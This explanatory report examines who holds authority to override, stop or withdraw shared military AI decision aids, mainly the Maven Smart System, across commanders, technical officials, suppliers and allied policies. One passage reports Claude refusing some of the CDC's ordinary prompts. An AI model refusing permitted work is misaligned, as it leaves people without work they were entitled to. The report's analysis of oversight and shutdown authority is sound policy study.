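# Human override and shutdown authority over shared military AI decision aids

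## What is a shared AI decision aid, and what does it mean to override or stop one?

An AI decision aid, which armed forces also call an AI decision support system, is software that uses AI to analyse information or recommend options to a military officer or official, who formally decides. Military staffs use these aids to search satellite images for enemy vehicles, rank possible targets, suggest weapons that could reach them and plan supplies. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, or Maven, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that all US combatant commands use it. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from all services in one region or for one function.

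Maven is a shared system, meaning that several commands, agencies or countries use it with common data, models or infrastructure. The simplest safeguard against a faulty tool is to stop using it, but sharing complicates this. If only one command stops, the others keep working with the same fault. Shutting the system down for everyone may take it away from commands that depend on it in the middle of an operation.

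### How a decision aid differs from an autonomous weapon

The research literature has no settled definition of a decision aid. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe one as having six functions: it takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base with other authorised users, and connects directly to existing combat systems. Such an aid transmits information as well as advising, so a mistake in one headquarters can reach another headquarters or a gun battery without anyone retyping it.

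An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", according to the Pentagon's 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these weapons from decision aids by how they lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision aid harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. The safeguard for a decision aid is therefore a person who can challenge, correct or ignore its output, and who does so despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

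American rules follow this division. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Weapons rules would then presumably cover much of what decision aids do.

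In practice, little separates a decision aid from a system that acts by itself. Blanchard and Bruun cite the Patriot air defence missile, which has a manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has found, and an automatic mode, where it engages by itself. Palantir maintains that people select and approve the targets in its software. But a Palantir manager told Janes, a defence publication, that the armed forces decide how far to automate targeting, within legal limits. Another representative described a strike in which the software sent a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only had to release the missile. Whether a system like Maven counts as a decision aid seems to depend less on its code than on what a command requires a human to do before the order goes out.

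### One detection on its way through Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to search drone footage with AI. According to Breaking Defense, two products now carry the name. NGA Maven is an image-analysis tool from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial imagery. The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines intelligence from all sources, including NGA's detections.

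Suppose a government or commercial satellite photographs a missile launcher. Its images are one feed among many. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command's version of Maven had 179 data sources in 2024. An NGA model scans the image and marks the launcher. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, by a targeting officer in that Army corps, describes what happens next there. The corps began experimenting with Maven in 2020. The detection appears at once on a map that the whole staff can see. Intelligence analysts and an artillery intelligence officer then compare it with lists that the commander approved beforehand, which set out the most valuable targets, the standards for accepting a target and the means of attacking it. If the launcher passes, it goes into Target Workbench, a tool inside Maven, where it receives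 a priority.

The software then proposes a ranked list of aircraft or launchers that could strike, which the user can compare by time, distance and fuel. A person with the authority to approve the strike chooses one and gives approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that after approval, Maven automatically sends the target data and the order to fire to the artillery's own command system, and a crew carries out the order.

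Large language models, the kind of AI that works with text, can look for patterns across thousands of detections or suggest courses of action. In the first months of 2026, the model in Maven was Claude, which the AI company Anthropic supplied through Palantir's platform.

NGA makes the image models, Palantir makes the platform and the ranking, an AI company makes the language model, and the command supplies the judgement and the force. The people involved may be in different countries. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes five soldiers who worked alongside a Maven field representative in an American air operations centre in Qatar and used the software to pass information to their brigade's fire control element in Jordan. In an exercise in January 2023, XVIII Airborne Corps sent targets from North Carolina to an artillery brigade in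 Nevada, which fired live ammunition. The corps also published another target through an air operations centre for a B-52 bomber.

An unintended output is a result that nobody meant the system to give, such as a false identification. Along this path, it could come from NGA's model, an outdated feed, the ranking or a user's mistaken click. The crew that receives the order probably has little way to tell which.

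The number of Maven users has grown quickly, from about 20,000 in May 2025. It reached about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, drove much of that growth. Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets there in 38 days, about 340 a day. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in October the Corps told organisations at all its levels to give authorised personnel their own accounts. NGA is a customer as well as a supplier, with a $28 million Palantir contract to widen access for its own analysts (MeriTalk, 2025).

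### What the users have in common

How far a stop reaches depends on what the users share. Most visibly, they share data. Maven's users all see the same live, synchronised picture, so a false position in a feed misleads everyone who relies on that part of the map.

Shared models are also used outside Maven. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes how the agency feeds its detections into several other platforms and shares models with partners, who use them in their own tools. Shutting down Maven would leave those models running elsewhere, and withdrawing a faulty model would affect people who have never used Maven.

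Maven also depends on underlying infrastructure. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), Marines reached Maven on a classified cloud, over the military's secret network, after registering with an identity service that NGA runs. A failure of the cloud or the login service could lock users out even if the AI were working. The infrastructure also supports more than targeting. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a 2024 Palantir statement that Maven provides the cloud, software and AI for the Pentagon's wider effort to connect command and control across the services.

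In the loosest form of sharing, one agency circulates a system's output to others, so an ally or a distant headquarters may act on it without ever using the system. Maven, for example, includes a tool that applies the rules on disclosing intelligence to foreigners and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. Switching off the system does not recall copies that have already been sent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the same danger in the spreadsheets that air planners use today. One headquarters might move a target to the no-strike list while another, working from an old copy, attacks it. They see a common system as the solution because everyone would see the current list. A shared system does spread corrections as fast as mistakes, provided that somebody makes the correction and the recipients are still connected.

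### The acts that people call a shutdown

People use "shutdown" for acts that differ widely in scope. The narrowest is an override, in which a person rejects or replaces a particular output while the system keeps running. A local stop ends only one command's or agency's use of a system or one of its functions. A system-wide stop ends the system's operation for all users. Between an override and a system-wide stop, there are also technical measures that change what the system produces but leave it running.

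Palantir and the Pentagon have said much more publicly about how detections move through Maven than about how an administrator would withdraw a model or cut a feed. The speeds in the table are therefore estimates based on how networked software usually works.

| Act | Reach | Likely speed | What other users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting one output (override) | One detection, target or recommendation; copies already sent elsewhere may survive | Seconds to minutes | Nothing at once, though the rejection may influence later versions of the model |
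| Switching off a function, such as automatic detection | One user, one command or everyone, depending on who changes the setting | Minutes for one user; longer for a central change | Nothing if the change is local; if it is central, they do that step by hand |
| Local stop | One command or agency | Minutes to hours, as the order passes down | That command's contributions to the common picture; they must reach it by other means |
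| Returning to an earlier model version | Every command and tool that uses the model | Hours to days if a tested version is ready; otherwise much longer | Whatever the newer version did better, such as recognising a new type of vehicle |
| Cutting a data feed | Everyone whose map or models draw on the feed | Minutes to hours | Sight of anything that only this source covered |
| System-wide stop | All users | Minutes to hours to block access; possibly months to replace the system | The common map, the target lists and the links to weapons |

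Some of these acts overlap. A command that switches off automatic detection for its own staff has stopped that function locally. Maven already lets individual users select and deselect types of data on their screens. This has an even narrower effect, because the feed continues for everyone else.

In Maven, one user's override can later affect other users. XVIII Airborne Corps analysts accept or reject the model's detections, and their decisions help to refine it. In June 2023 the corps had its analysts review thousands of detections from the areas of three combatant commands, and NGA and the Army's research laboratory captured the results to improve future models. Good rejections in one headquarters can therefore improve the tool for everyone, though careless acceptances could presumably make it worse.

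Withdrawing a model can take far longer than switching it off, as the removal of Claude showed. Early in 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily turn on other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. The dispute was over contract terms, not a dangerous fault, so the case is weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon would act in an emergency. It does suggest that the speed of a withdrawal depends on whether a replacement is ready.

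For the same reason, a system-wide stop becomes more disruptive every year. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. In exercises, roughly 20 people from XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The staff saving may be smaller in combat than in exercises, but a headquarters that has cut staff because of such figures can't return to the old method just by switching off the new one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that pressure to cut people and time from decisions could leave armed forces less able to cope when a decision aid fails.

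### Where the power to stop comes from

Command over forces is the most familiar source of this authority. A commander can forbid subordinates to use Maven, or to act on its detections without other confirmation, and the order binds everyone below them in the chain of command. A combatant command can also affect units through their access to Maven, since some Marine headquarters get their accounts through one. But a commander's authority covers only their own forces. A general in Europe who finds a fault in NGA's model can order those forces not to rely on it, but can only warn commanders in the Pacific.

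Technical control covers every user but carries no authority over troops. Part of it lies with the program office, which buys, maintains and changes a system. Another part lies with the authorizing official, who accepts the system's security risk and can grant or withdraw its permission to operate. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a Pentagon memo of March 2026 moved both functions for Maven away from NGA, placing the program office under the chief digital and AI officer and the authorizing role under the research and engineering directorate. NGA still makes image models, and whoever runs the servers also has some technical control.

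Who that is depends partly on the contract. The same memo placed Maven's contracts under an existing Army agreement with Palantir. A customer can end a licence or let it lapse, and a supplier can refuse to renew or insist on conditions. Official descriptions of the arrangement differ. The Marine Corps says Maven is government-owned and contractor-operated, and that its data belong to the Pentagon. Stanley has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service", and says he would rather pay for a licence than own software. Perhaps the government owns the data and its own installation while Palantir owns the underlying code. Under any of these arrangements, an official who orders a technical change may need a contractor's employees to make it.

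The analyst or commander in the field, who is most likely to notice a false target, therefore has the narrowest power to stop the decision aid. The officials who could stop it everywhere may hear of the error late and know little about what a unit under fire would lose without the aid. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name one accountable individual in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That person would answer for the strike but might not control the model, the feed or the contract behind it. It remains unsettled who may stop a shared decision aid, whether for one command or for all of them, who answers when its errors pass from one agency to another, and whether one person can hold both responsibilities.

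## Who may stop a shared system inside one country's armed forces?

In the United States, nobody below the Secretary of Defense, except a deputy acting in the Secretary's name, both commands all of Maven's military users and controls the software they share. The table shows who may stop what. Few of the rules behind it mention AI, so several entries are based on the office holder's general authority.

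| Holder | What they may stop | For whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One output, by rejecting it | The operator's own task | The commander's orders and targeting procedures |
| Combatant commander | Any use of the system, or of one function | Forces under that command | Title 10 of the US Code, section 164 |
| Program office | Models, functions, feeds or accounts, through technical changes | Potentially all users | The Feinberg memo of March 2026 and the contract with Palantir |
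| Authorizing official | The system's operation, by refusing or withdrawing permission | All users of the system that the permission covers | The Pentagon's Instruction 8510.01 on cyber risk |
| US Cyber Command, which defends military networks | A system's connection to those networks | Any Pentagon organisation | Joint doctrine on cyberspace operations |
| Secretary of Defense | Any use or operation of the system | The whole department | Title 10, sections 113 and 162 |

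### Commanders, services and operators

Section 164 lets a combatant commander direct subordinate forces in whatever the mission requires, which includes ordering them to stop or limit their use of Maven. No program office has to agree, so this power probably takes effect faster than any other in the table.

The effects of stopping a shared system in one command depend on which command it is. Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies around the world, told DefenseScoop that it uses Maven while supporting several combatant commanders at once. If Transportation Command alone stopped using Maven, it could disrupt the plans of commanders who had no complaint about the system.

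Most units also belong to a military service, which trains and equips them and may supply their accounts. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a licence which took effect on 1 October 2026 lets Marines use Maven on any network open to their command, not only the secret one. The Corps could presumably close accounts on one network and leave the others open. The Corps also encourages each command to choose a Maven "implementation lead". That person would be well placed to carry out a local stop, although the announced job is to bring Maven into use.

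An operator's power to override comes from the commander, through procedures that set out who may confirm a target. The doctrine behind those procedures is changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision describes current practice as a human starting each action, and a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With such systems, a person could no longer prevent an action by doing nothing, and would have to notice a mistake and step in before the action was over. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

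### How a system gets permission to operate, and loses it

A Pentagon computer system normally needs an authorizing official's permission before it handles real work. Instruction 8510.01 applies the Risk Management Framework, a method that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies. In outline, it works like this:

1. The system's owner defines its boundary, meaning the software, servers and connections it includes, and rates the harm that a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability would do.
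2. The owner selects security controls to match, such as login checks and activity logs, and builds them in.
3. An assessor tests the controls and reports the weaknesses. The owner writes a plan to fix them.
4. The authorizing official reads these documents and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can grant permission, attach conditions or refuse. Permission often lasts up to three years, or for as long as continuous monitoring shows acceptable risk.
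5. The owner keeps monitoring the system and reports significant changes, which may lead the official to decide again.

Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that approvals can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon is reviewing them. In September 2025, the Pentagon had already announced a successor framework that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

A second agency that wants to use the system doesn't have to repeat all the tests. Its own authorizing official can read the first agency's documents and accept the risk for the second agency. The Pentagon calls this reciprocity, and NIST calls the resulting decision an "authorization to use". A shared system may therefore have one permission to operate, many local acceptances of risk, and separate approvals to connect to individual networks.

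Officials can reverse these decisions. Under NIST's framework, if the official responsible for a running system denies it permission to operate, activity on it halts. For a system like Maven, that would be a system-wide stop, at least for the installation that the permission covers. If only the second agency's official withdraws acceptance, the stop is local. An authorizing official would probably first try conditions and a deadline for repairs, because a full withdrawal would cut off every user and a fresh approval may take months.

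The process is better suited to handling security breaches than model errors. "Integrity" here means that nobody has improperly altered the data or code, so a detector on a secure server could mistake buses for missile launchers and the system may still have no security fault. An authorizing official could treat the errors as a risk to the mission, but the framework sets no rate of false detections at which permission must end.

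Officials are currently under pressure to approve systems. Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. The order covers only counter-drone systems. If one service, command or agency has cleared such a system, commanders facing the same threat must be able to rely on that body's paperwork. Whoever rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an approval authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the Secretary's front office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later reissued the guidance.

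Commanders facing drones have good reason to want quick answers. But if the Pentagon applied the same reciprocity to decision aids, one agency's testing mistake could affect other agencies that copied its approval. Those agencies would then need to be told at once if the first agency withdrew it. Executive Gov's summary of the order includes no such requirement.

### The network defenders and the Secretary

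US Cyber Command defends the Pentagon's networks, mainly through a subordinate headquarters called the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command. Joint doctrine gives it "directive authority for cyberspace operations", which lets it issue network-security orders to Pentagon organisations outside its own chain of command. Strategic Command, then responsible for network defence, issued a similar order in 2008, when it banned USB drives across the department after malicious software from one got into classified networks.

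In an emergency, this might be the fastest way to cut Maven off from everyone. But its purpose is security, so Cyber Command could plainly act if an enemy had planted false detections in a feed. It is much less clear whether it could act just because NGA's latest model had become less accurate.

The Secretary's authority has no such limit. Section 113 gives the Secretary authority over the whole department, and under section 162 the chain of command normally runs from the President through the Secretary to the combatant commanders. So the Secretary can both order the technical stop and tell commanders how to carry on without the system. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, does not command the combatant commanders. President Trump, who is above the Secretary in the chain of command, gave the order to phase out Claude.

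Getting the right information to the Secretary is difficult. An analyst in Qatar who notices a run of false detections might report it through Central Command or to Maven's program office. Central Command could quickly protect its own forces, and the program office could investigate. But if only one headquarters reports the problem, the program office may not recognise a fault in the shared model, and the Pentagon has not published a threshold for when such reports must reach the Secretary.

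### What has changed for Maven since March 2026

In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg set out to make Maven a program of record, an established programme with its own line in the defence budget. He hoped this would "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management", according to DefenseScoop, which obtained the memo. The almost two dozen tasks he gave officials included transferring NGA's two roles. Administration was to go to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), and the authorizing duties, which also cover Maven's commercial cloud, to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

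The CDAO's chief has reported to Michael since August 2025, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Once the transfer is complete, Michael can direct both the people who change Maven and those who permit it to run. That should make a technical stop easier to coordinate, but it also means that the official in charge of spreading Maven oversees the judgement about whether its risks are acceptable. NGA had both jobs before, so Feinberg neither removed nor created an independent check.

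NGA's image models remain outside Michael's control. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that, as she read the directive, nothing would change for NGA's own Maven, at least in theory (*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*). If a detector were faulty, NGA might then have to correct the model while the CDAO kept its detections out of the Maven Smart System.

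Michael's directorate could change the transfer timetable on Feinberg's behalf if it found that a task would harm the delivery of Maven to the forces. The passages that DefenseScoop published don't cover what happens if the forces need somebody to withdraw Maven. Northern Command told the publication that it expected no disruption from the move, and Transportation Command had no concerns. Several other commands referred questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security.

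The deadline for all this was the end of September 2026, but the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed meeting it. The Marine Corps licence started on 1 October, which shows that access was growing but not that the authorizing duties had moved. In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. According to Executive Gov, it still supports Maven, and the department says that existing programmes will continue as before. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the renamed office to tell the public more, as the CDAO used to.

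Over the summer the office also gained a Maven program director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury. Her official biography, cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, describes the job as enabling Maven's expansion and integration across the joint force. Anonymous sources in the article said she is also working on plans for a wider command-and-control office, which would combine Maven with another CDAO product, Edge Data Mesh. Neither description mentions a power to stop the system. As director, she would presumably have a large part in deciding whether to roll back a model or disable a function. But doing either during a war would take a tool away from four-star commanders, so a colonel would surely want someone senior to approve it first.

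The program office may not stay where it is. Feinberg asked Michael for a plan to speed up the Pentagon's effort to connect command and control across the services. He also asked Michael to consider appointing a single program manager for the whole effort and moving Maven permanently into that manager's office. The CDAO keeps Maven until Feinberg approves the plan. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that such a manager would bring accountability "which seems to have been missing".

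### The "governable" principle and the weapons directive

The Pentagon made its strongest published commitment to stopping faulty AI in February 2020, when the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles. The fifth, "governable", commits the department to designing AI that fulfils its intended functions, while keeping "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principles cover the department's AI capabilities in general, so they apply to Maven as well as to weapons.

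But the principle is an engineering commitment that somebody will be able to turn the system off. It leaves open who that is and whether they need permission. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that proposed the principles, had suggested wording about "human or automated" disengagement, which the final version left out. "Unintended behavior" is also hard to define for an image model. Its developers know that it will misidentify some objects, so a single false detection may fall within expected performance. Perhaps the principle applies once errors exceed the rate testers accepted or follow a pattern nobody foresaw. Commanders and program officials could reasonably disagree about when that had happened.

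The Department of Defense makes the idea more concrete in Directive 3000.09, but only for weapons. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must have clear procedures for trained operators to turn its functions on and off. If it can't complete an attack within the limits of time and place that its commander intended, it must end the attack or get operator input before continuing. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. If developers change an approved weapon's algorithms so substantially that it no longer fits the original approval, the officials must review it again.

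Because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", a new version of an image model can reach Maven's users without this senior review, although other testing rules may apply. Maven is arguably part of a weapon system whenever it sends target data straight to a launcher. CSIS's proposal to regulate the whole kill chain would count it as part of one by changing the definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* makes the related point that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit in categories based on how a weapon selects and attacks its target.

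Even for weapons, the directive is much clearer about who approves a system than about who withdraws it. Combatant commanders must use weapons as their designers intended and their testers certified, which implies a duty to stop using a weapon outside those limits. The CDAO monitors AI in weapons and advises the Secretary, while other offices watch for changes that call for more testing. The directive's list of responsibilities does not assign anyone to switch off a fielded system across all commands.

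A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as keeping a human operator in the loop. The directive's actual standard is looser, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and letting officials approve weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The same official said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. With Maven, neither the operator nor most of the commanders above them can change the software.

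President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by about 3 September 2026. By early December, the Pentagon had not published a new version, though officials may have finished a draft or issued guidance internally. The 2023 text is therefore still the only one the public can read. After this update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year.

At least one senator wants the discussion to cover decision aids. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked which staff were responsible for limiting civilian harm from such systems. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

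### The President's memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update to the directive. The memorandum applies to AI throughout the national security agencies, so it covers decision aids. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and "controllable". Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and to "take corrective action as needed".

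This definition is broader but weaker than "governable". It is broader because monitoring outcomes would catch a secure system that gives bad answers, which the security process might miss. It is weaker because corrective action could be anything from a software patch to a system-wide stop, and the definition doesn't specify who takes it. As long as the faults stayed small, an agency could meet the definition with a help desk that corrects detections one at a time.

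The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise "authority, direction, and control" towards a lawful objective. American law uses the phrase "authority, direction, and control" for the Secretary's power over the department, including its civilian offices. On that reading, the line from Michael down to Maven's program office is also a chain of command. The definition then fits several chains, and it gives no rule for when a combatant commander wants Maven on and a technical official wants it off. The decision would return to the Secretary, their common superior.

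NSPM-11 also makes commanders, directors and agency heads at every level of command "responsible and accountable". In context, the obligations they must meet concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Reading the sentence as assigning responsibility for a false target would be a stretch. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and recovering from malfunctions, but the public text does not use the term again.

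The memorandum's most direct power to remove a product depends on the supplier's conduct. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Separately, suppliers must not be able to disable a system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Both rules are meant to keep dependable tools available, but the memorandum contains no similar order to prepare for withdrawing a tool that has gone wrong.

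More detailed rules may follow, or may already exist. Trump cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, and gave officials 90 days to issue a replacement policy for national security systems. That policy should match M-25-21, the guidance for other federal AI, as far as is appropriate. M-25-21 directs agencies to discontinue a high-impact use of AI if it doesn't meet minimum safeguards. If officials applied that rule to military decision aids, they would have a clear ground for stopping one, but they would still have to say who decides when a system has many users.

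### What Congress might add

Congress could settle part of this question in the defence authorisation act for 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. Its sections on autonomous weapons and military AI would require systems to let a person intervene or end an operation, and to have a fail-safe that allows manual control. Systems would also have to give their controllers enough monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

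For a shared system, the repository may matter more than the off switch. If five headquarters each record a few odd detections, an official who sees all the reports can spot a fault that looks like bad luck at any one headquarters. According to Liang, though, the text requires a means of termination but doesn't name an official who could use it on behalf of every command.

The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The subcommittee print published by the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, an update of the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and a review of who does what in cybersecurity. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would create an Under Secretary for cyber, information and networks, who might take over some of the roles in the table above. It would also permit a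 combatant command for robotic systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is already organising one, called Autonomous Warfare Command.

The committees had approved these provisions only as drafts, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's would become law. Last year's act did less about stopping systems. It set up a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI and required a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

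### Unpublished rules

Published American rules don't name a person who must order a system-wide stop of Maven, but an unpublished rule might. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. The revised targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the only publicly available version dates from 2018. The Marine Corps has promised a separate Maven implementation plan and keeps its training material on a restricted site. Maven's permission to operate presumably has conditions, which may specify when the program office should disconnect a feed or whom it should call at night.

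Keeping some of this secret is sensible, because an enemy who knew what would trigger a shutdown could try to provoke one. The case for keeping the responsible official's title secret is much weaker. If no such official exists, Maven's users and the public have an equal need to know that.

### Britain and Australia

The British Ministry of Defence applies its rules to a wider range of systems. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers AI across the department, from office software to weapons, so a decision aid doesn't have to count as a weapon for the rules to apply. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it follows the ministry's ethical principles, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people.

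This gives British staff a named officer to approach, which many American users of Maven may lack. But each officer covers only one organisation. If the Army and the Royal Air Force shared a faulty model, each service's officer could press for a stop within that service, but a decision for both would have to come from someone above them or from whoever ran the system.

Australia's government-wide AI policy requires civilian agencies to name accountable officials and, under its 2025 revision, an accountable owner for each use of AI it covers. The policy does not apply to the defence portfolio, which sets its own rules. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the standards that Australia's partners have published for AI in targeting. It also offers five draft working procedures for units, because the formal doctrine process had not yet released any.

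## Can the company that supplies the system switch it off?

A supplier can usually switch off software that runs on its own servers. If the software runs on government-controlled servers, the supplier may have no way to reach it. In that case, it can influence the system only through the next version, the next contract and any behaviour it built in before delivery. Maven has several suppliers, so the answer may differ between the language model and Palantir's platform.

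### What changes on the government's servers

The table compares the two arrangements for typical software, though a contract can alter any entry.

| Means | On the supplier's servers | On government-controlled classified servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The supplier can close an account within minutes | The supplier has no connection to close, but whoever runs the servers does |
| Licence | The supplier can refuse to renew it and lock users out | The supplier has the same legal right, but the software keeps running unless it contains an expiry date or licence check |
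| Updates | The supplier can change the product without the customer doing anything | Government staff or contractors must install each new version, and can test it first |
| Withdrawal of a model version | Users lose it on the day the supplier retires it | The delivered copy stays, but the supplier can end support or decline to provide a successor |
| Built-in refusals | The supplier can tighten or loosen them at any time | They arrive with the model, and the supplier needs a new version to change them |

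The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The account rests on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the department or a main contractor, it can't see the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can step in during a conversation, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read.

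Built-in refusals are the only means of control the supplier keeps when the system moves to classified servers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. An officer comparing courses of action in Maven would experience a similar refusal as a small outage limited to one request.

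Palantir probably has more practical control over Maven than Anthropic does, because its staff help to operate the software as well as write it. A military that owns the servers still depends on Palantir. Poland signed a five-year Maven deal worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026, and its defence minister said that all servers and data would stay with the Polish forces. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* replied that this did not settle who would update the software or what Poland would do if the contract ended.

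### Suppliers that did restrict a military user

SpaceX has restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink, its satellite internet service. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces using Starlink to control drones. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said later that year that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. According to its sources, soldiers lost communications, surveillance drones lost contact and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

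In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said the company's review had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article.

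Both cases fit the middle column of the table, although neither product was an AI decision aid. The supplier ran the service, so it could cut off a region or a subscription without interrupting its other customers. The effect on users depended heavily on how much warning they got. Unit 8200 seems to have had weeks to move its data, whereas the Ukrainian units in the Reuters account had no notice.

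### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

Section 2(c) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 is meant to keep American suppliers from being able to switch off military AI systems. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of" an AI system that the forces depend on, or disable, degrade or "materially modify" it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause covers what a company is able to do, so a promise never to use a remote switch would not be enough. But the clause is an instruction to agencies, and it binds a supplier only once an agency has put it in a contract or designed the system to match.

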